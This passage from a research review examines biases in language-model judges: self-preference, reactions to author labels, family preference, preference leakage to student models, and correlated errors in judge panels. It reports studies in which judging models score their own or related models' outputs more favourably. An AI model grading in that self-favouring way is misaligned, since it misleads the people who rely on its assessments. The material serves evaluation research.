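Chae and colleagues also fitted an alternative model that keeps all ten judges. The original model assumes that every judge has the same β. The alternative gives each judge its own β and estimates the average and the spread. The average was still +0.181, but its interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so it no longer differed significantly from zero. The interval is wide because the judges' effects varied, with a standard deviation of 0.41. With ten judges, that makes the standard error of the average about 0.41/√10, or 0.13.

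This is some evidence that the exclusion did not produce the result, but not the confirmation the team takes it to be. The alternative model gives no clear evidence of average self-preference, but it does not rule out an effect of up to 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. The narrow interval around +0.003 also depends on assuming that all judges share one effect. If the eight judges vary as much as the ten did, the interval should be about ±0.28.

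For anyone choosing a judge, the spread between judges matters more than the average. If judges' effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.41, about two thirds of judges favour their own selections and one third mark them down. Even if the average were zero, a particular judge could still be biased. Under blind judging, the paper reports a small opposite effect, but only for originality, and it is not significant in the alternative model.

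Chae and colleagues argue that the blind result also counts against familiarity as a cause, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. This seems a weak test of the idea that judges prefer wording they find predictable, because none of the models wrote the 200 sentences.

### Telling the judge whose choice it is

For the label test, the team gave each judge 40 pairs of selections. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally in the blind test. The judge now scored each selection separately, once described as "your own selection" and once as the choice of "another language model", so one of the descriptions was always false.

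Selections the judge had actually made averaged 4.92 under the first description and 4.50 under the second. Selections by other models averaged 4.91 and 4.48. Changing the description shifted scores by about 0.43 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores to selections described as their own. The true author made almost no difference, but the team had matched the pairs on the judge's own blind scores, so a difference was unlikely from the start.

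Compared with their earlier blind scores, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections described as "your own selection" and lower scores to those attributed to "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections described as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those attributed to another model, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. Averaged over the ten judges, the first description added 0.15 points and the second subtracted 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap was a penalty for other models.

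That penalty is hard to interpret because the description "another language model" implies both that the selection is not the judge's own and that a machine made it. A third description, such as "another person's selection", would have separated the two effects.

In a follow-up with written text, the ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them in a uniform style. Describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, or about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story selections. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility by 0.12, so it does not simply make a judge more generous.

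Both experiments had judges score one item at a time. Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference in direct comparisons, so labels might do more harm there. Even a shift of 0.43 points would decide the winner in many close pairs.

### Reputation and self-preference

Chae and colleagues deliberately named no models, because a model's reputation can affect how a judge scores it. A judge that scores "Claude" highly may do so because the judge is itself Claude or because Claude has a good reputation. Separating these explanations requires comparing how a judge responds to its own name with how other judges respond to the same name.

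Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. For each of ten titles, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post and then chose the best of the three. The team showed the posts without model names, with the correct names, and with the names switched in two ways.

Without names, each model chose its own post 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. With the right names, Gemini chose its own posts 11% of the time, down from 45%. When the same posts were labelled "Claude", Gemini chose them 51% of the time. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they carried its own name, 54% when they carried ChatGPT's, and 18% when they carried Gemini's.

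Gemini's reaction to its own name is the reverse of self-preference. Adding the right names raised Claude's votes for its own posts by 13 points, but it also raised ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts by 11. Most of Claude's apparent favouritism towards its own name was therefore a preference for Claude that ChatGPT shared. The study used only ten titles and reports no significance tests, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the changes are large.

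Judges are also affected by labels that say only whether a human or an AI wrote an answer. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions, each with one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o. They labelled every answer "Human Authored" in one condition and "AI-Generated" in the other. All eight judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same answer higher trust ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were significant. Forty people also gave higher ratings under the human label, averaging 3.80 on a five-point scale compared with 3.67 under the AI label.

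This bias works against answers labeled as AI-written, even though the judges are themselves language models. All eight judges trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' whatever the label, so an accurate "AI-Generated" label partly offset their preference for model-written text. This doesn't justify showing labels, since two biases of unknown size will rarely cancel exactly.

Sun and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each token as it produces its score. Open models gave each token of the label more attention than each token of the answer, and the difference was larger for the human label. This difference does not explain the scores, because a meaningless placebo label received the most attention. The size of label effects also depends on the task. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgments of fallacious arguments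 more than language models' judgments.

### What remains when the names are gone

Sun et al. and Saraf et al. both recommend blind judging, which takes almost no effort and removes the entire effect of showing the judge an author's name. None of these studies had reference labels, so they do not show whether blind judging also makes verdicts more accurate. A model's name is some evidence of whether its answer is right, since some models are right more often than others, but a benchmark should not reward a model for its reputation.

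On 200 of their medical questions, Ansari and colleagues had eight judges rank the same eight answers twice, once with the models' names hidden and once with them shown. Judges placed their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when the names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when they were shown. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, separated the effect of the text from that of the file name. Three models each wrote 30 texts, and each model scored the writing in all 90 from 0 to 10. The file name shown with each text was either neutral or credited the text to a person or a model. The middle column below shows how many extra points a judge gave its own family's texts under a neutral file name, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality. The last column shows how many more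 points the judge gave those texts when the file name credited its own family rather than a rival.

| Judge | Preference for own text, no author named | Effect of own name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.338 | +0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.281 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.551 | +0.157 |

The text mattered far more than the name for all three judges, and the effect of Claude's own name was not statistically significant. The effect of the name also differed in direction between judges, as it had in the story experiment, so an average over the three, about +0.2, would not represent any of them.

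The effect of an author's name on a score can vary as much between documents as between judges. In a separate test on four documents written by Popov, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored texts credited to Claude 0.10 points lower on average than texts credited to its rivals. But Claude's name raised an exam answer's score by 0.75 points and lowered a book extract's by 0.56. An audit that finds no average effect of labels could easily miss errors of this size.

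It is unclear why Chae and colleagues found so little blind self-preference when Ansari and colleagues found it in every judge. The medical answers contained the judges' own prose and the story selections did not, which suggests that the preference is tied to the writing. But shared belief may also play a part in the medical results, and hiding names does not remove it. Barzdukas and colleagues still had harmful votes to correct when their prompt concealed who had written each news summary.

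Removing the name may not even conceal the author. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to say who had written a single unlabelled text, without giving them a list of candidates. On texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company at least 97% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 59% of the time, and even that was mostly because it tended to answer "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" whatever it read. Even the best models almost never named the exact version of a recent model.

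These results are much stronger than those in *Know Thyself?*, which reported failures a year earlier. They show that models can identify where a text came from when asked, but not whether they do so while judging. GPT-6.1 Sol was poor at naming companies but still preferred its own family's texts in Popov's experiment, so self-preference does not seem to require this kind of recognition. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a judge can't tell who wrote an unlabelled text.

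Some systems label authorship by design. In self-refinement, the prompt usually tells the model that the draft is its own. In a multi-agent debate, several models exchange and revise answers, and each sees which answer was its own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these markers so that a model could not tell its own answer from a peer's. They report that models gave in to a peer far more often than they clung to their own answer, so in debates the markers mostly cause the opposite of self-preference.

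Labels can also reach the judge through file names, metadata or phrases such as "your previous answer". *Same Text, Different Filename* includes a small exploratory run in which a label's effect depended on how the judge received the text. When an exam answer was pasted into the prompt, Claude's name raised the score Sonnet gave it from 3.56 to 4.25. When Sonnet opened the answer as an uploaded file, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

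A developer who cannot remove every source label can change the labels to test whether they affect the judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes one such test, in which a judge sees the same summaries with no source labels, true labels, swapped labels and uninformative placebo labels. If the verdicts differ between the true and swapped conditions, the judge is using the labels. If the verdicts stay the same and the judge still favours its own text, something in the text is causing the preference, and hiding the author will not help.

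## Handing the verdict to other models

Using a judge that wrote none of the answers removes self-preference in the strict sense, whatever its cause, without changing the answers or the prompt. The new judge may still favour the model that wrote an answer, perhaps because the two belong to the same family or make the same mistakes, or because that model was trained on text the judge wrote. A common extension, which Mahbub and Feng also recommend, is a panel in which several models judge each pair and the majority decides.

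### Family preference when no judge scores its own answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference in four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. That makes 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 verdicts. The paper states that no judge scored its own answers. For each judge, an answer scored 1 if it won in both orders and 0.5 if it won in only one. A judge's support for a family is the average score that family received from the judge.

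The obvious measure of family preference is a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others. But if Qwen writes the best answers, even a fair Qwen judge will support Qwen most. Awuni and colleagues instead compare the four judges on the same family's answers:

family preference = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges j,

where P(j, f) is judge j's support for family f. As in Ansari and colleagues' test, the quality of the answers cancels out.

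| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(The paper gives the obvious measure only for Qwen and Yi. The other two values follow from the first column, because each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.)

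Under the corrected measure, the preference is positive and statistically significant for all four families, averaging 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). It is 7.6 points for both the Qwen and Yi judges, although Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair under the uncorrected measure.

The same correction changes the interpretation of an earlier result. Pombal and colleagues report that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on medical questions, particularly the small Gemma-3-4B. Relative to each judge's average error, Gemma-3-27B overrated Gemma-3-4B by 4.4 points out of 100, but Qwen3-30B and Llama 4 Maverick also overrated it, by 4.9 and 3.3 points. Only Gemma-3-4B stands out as a judge, because it overrated the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points. No other judge overrated either of them by more than 0.7.

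As an independent check on quality, two people labelled 400 of Awuni and colleagues' pairs without knowing who wrote them, and agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to a statistical model of the votes barely changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. But they disagreed on a third of the pairs, so they may have missed small differences in quality.

Familiarity may explain much of the effect. The judge assigned an average log-probability per token of −0.69 to text from its own family and −1.38 to other text, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the team added this difference to the statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%. They caution against reading 61% as the share of the effect caused by familiarity, since a common origin could make a text both more predictable to the judge and more appealing to it.

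The paper does not state which size of model wrote the answers. Its main run used each family's larger model as the judge, and later runs used the smaller one on the same answers. Each family had only two sizes, so the judges in either the main run or the later runs were apparently judging their own text. If the smaller models wrote the answers, as the claim about the main run implies, then judges favoured their own text by 4.6 to 6.6 points, no more than they favoured text by the other model in their family. Żatuchin's reanalysis also found that models favour passages by related models almost as much as their own.

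Some judges show no family preference. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two models marked their own and each other's answers against a list of requirements. 5.6 Luna gave its own answers 0.874 and Sonnet 5's 0.886, while Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Luna therefore scored its own answers 0.012 below Sonnet 5's, and Sonnet 5 scored them 0.003 below, a negligible difference of 0.009. The test used only one model per family, so it cannot separate family preference from self-preference.

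### Estimating self-bias and family bias together

With human scores, one can estimate both biases at once. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained people also scored every answer. The team fitted

judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (own answers only) + λ (relatives' answers only) + effect of the quality being scored.

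Here β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones, γ is self-bias and λ is family bias. In the paper's example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. This roughly fits Awuni and colleagues' results, in which Llama had the smallest family preference. The biases are about 0.02, but the judges' average scores lie mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias that size can change the order of two strong models.

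Noise in the human scores could account for part of this. When people miss some of the difference between a good answer and an average one, a judge that detects it will appear to overrate the good answer. Strong models write more good answers, so they would appear to overrate themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the study. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human scores can inflate their estimates. They found similar biases when they used scores from other language models as the reference, which is some reassurance.

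A developer who has such estimates can keep the judge and subtract its bias from its scores. This corrects the averages on a leaderboard but not individual verdicts, because it lowers deserved and undeserved high scores by the same amount.

### Students of the judge

Developers often train a new "student" model on text written by an existing model, which may then favour that student when acting as a judge. To test this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, took versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B without assistant training and trained copies of each on 30,000 answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B. The three teacher models then judged pairs of students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

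The leakage score compares how two teachers judge the same two students. Each student's result is the amount by which its win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges, as a fraction of that average. The score is the mean of the two results. If GPT-4o gives its student 80% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 60%, the result for GPT-4o's student is (80 − 70)/70, or 14%. Gemini's student wins 40% with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o, so its result is (40 − 30)/30, or 33%. The leakage score is then about 24%, although both judges prefer GPT-4o's student. A high score therefore shows that the two judges disagree in the direction that leakage predicts, but not that each prefers its own student.

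| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 may write and judge so much alike that neither strongly favors its own student over the other's. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but results from three teachers are weak evidence for that.

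For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the team also varied the link between teacher and judge. The score stayed at 19% to 22% when the teacher had been trained on the judge's text. It fell to 8.9% when closely related models, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the judging, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Replacing a judge with a closely related model therefore removed more than half of the effect, but not all.

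The judges identified their students' text no better than chance, so their preference does not seem to depend on recognizing it. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time, against 33% by chance, which shows that the text does carry traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

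In a separate test, the team used human-labeled pairs of answers in which one answer came from a student model trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer than wrongly rejected it. Correcting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing did not help.

A rule against a model judging other models trained on its output would be hard to enforce, because developers seldom publish their training data. Li and colleagues also found that leakage grew steadily with the share of the judge's text in the training set, with no safe threshold.

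### Judges that make the same mistakes

Models from different developers can also share beliefs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define the similarity of two models on multiple-choice questions as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. If each question has four options and each model is right half the time, chance agreement is 33%, because independent models would both be right on 25% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 8%. If the models actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.33)/0.67, or 0.4.

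The team had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges saw no answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, so the team then controlled for accuracy. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

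A judge that shares beliefs with the models it grades would produce this pattern without any favouritism. Of two equally accurate models, the one that agrees with the judge more often would get the higher mark, even if no model judged its own answers. Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models available by early 2025, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. They could not vary similarity on its own, so their evidence is correlational.

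### When a majority vote cancels a bias

Suppose two answers are equally good. One comes from a model in family X and the other from a model in family W, and none of the judges wrote either. A judge from family X votes for the X answer 70% of the time, a judge from family W does so 30% of the time, and an unrelated judge 50%. If the judges vote independently, the X answer wins this often:

| Judges | Wins for the X answer |
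|---|---|
| One from X | 70% |
| One from X, two unrelated | 60% |
| Two from X, one unrelated | 70% |
| Three from X | 78% |
| One from X, one from W, one unrelated | 50% |

In a panel of two X judges and one unrelated judge, both X judges choose the X answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. They split in another 42%, and the unrelated judge chooses the X answer in half of those, which adds 21%. The panel therefore chooses the X answer in 70% of cases, so it is as biased as a single X judge and costs three times as much. Replacing one X judge with a second unrelated judge halves the bias. Using a judge from W as the replacement instead removes the bias, because the two family preferences cancel.

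A vote can do better when one answer is clearly worse. If the X answer is worse and two unrelated judges both judge it worse, they outvote the X judge. But if two of the three judges are X models and both favour the worse answer, the panel chooses it by two votes to one. And if the worse answer contains a mistake that all three judges would make, they all choose it, even if they come from different families.

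### Tests of real panels

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five models from different families: Gemma-3-27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The majority vote was at least as accurate as each member and showed less self-preference, but some remained. The model that wrote each answer still had one of the five votes. Pombal and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to having accurate judges on the panel, and less to the mix of families. Self-preference also fell when they dropped requirements that judges often disagreed on.

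Awuni and colleagues measured how much the choice of judges affects outcomes, using the majority verdict of all four model families as the reference. They report that a panel in which one judge shares a family with one of the contestants changed 18.5% of outcomes. Family preference probably accounts for only part of this, because any change of judges alters some close verdicts. Removing one family from the four-family panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, and using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3%. The Gemma judge reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, so most of its disagreement with the panel probably comes from position bias.

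A panel is also supposed to be more accurate than one judge, and there the evidence is discouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows or contradicts. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

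where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. Five judges already provide 1.96, and at that correlation no number of judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
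| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Choosing judges from different families did not help much. Judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and correlated at 0.60. A panel with one judge per family was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were still wrong 9% of the time, so even a unanimous panel can supply wrong reference labels.

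The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair because, without the labels, nobody knows which judge is best. Some of the shared "errors" on MNLI may be reasonable readings of sentences on which people disagree. Kohli did not test self-preference, and correlated errors matter less for it. If only one member favours an answer because of who wrote it, the others can outvote it even when the members share many other mistakes. A panel can therefore be fairer than a single judge without being more accurate.

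Two further studies agree that large panels offer little benefit. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of two to five judges on ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Two judges were enough to reduce bias, and going beyond three added little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) warns that majority voting does not reliably improve accuracy, particularly when the votes come from repeated runs of one model.

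### Costs

Using three judges and testing each with both answer orders takes six runs per pair, compared with two for a single judge. Smaller judges can offset the expense. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Verga and colleagues in which a varied panel of small models outperformed one large judge for as little as one-seventh of the cost.

Barring the strongest model from judging its own answers can make the verdicts less accurate. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but also the most biased towards its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 95% of the requirements correctly, 2 points fewer than GPT-5, and Llama 4 Maverick marked 79% correctly. Having Claude judge GPT-5's code therefore looks worthwhile, but having Llama judge it would probably add more errors than it removes. If only one model can judge a task competently, there may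 be no acceptable replacement.

Self-refinement and some forms of training have a model grade its own answers, so excluding it as the judge means using another model at every step. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make such training degenerate sooner, though they have not tested this. Training with an outside judge may also improve a model more. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models gained more when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

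However, training with an outside judge can pass on that judge's preferences. When Li and colleagues trained students on a teacher's choices between pairs of answers, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when they trained students on the teacher's text. A developer who trains a model on one judge's verdicts should therefore still test it with a different judge.
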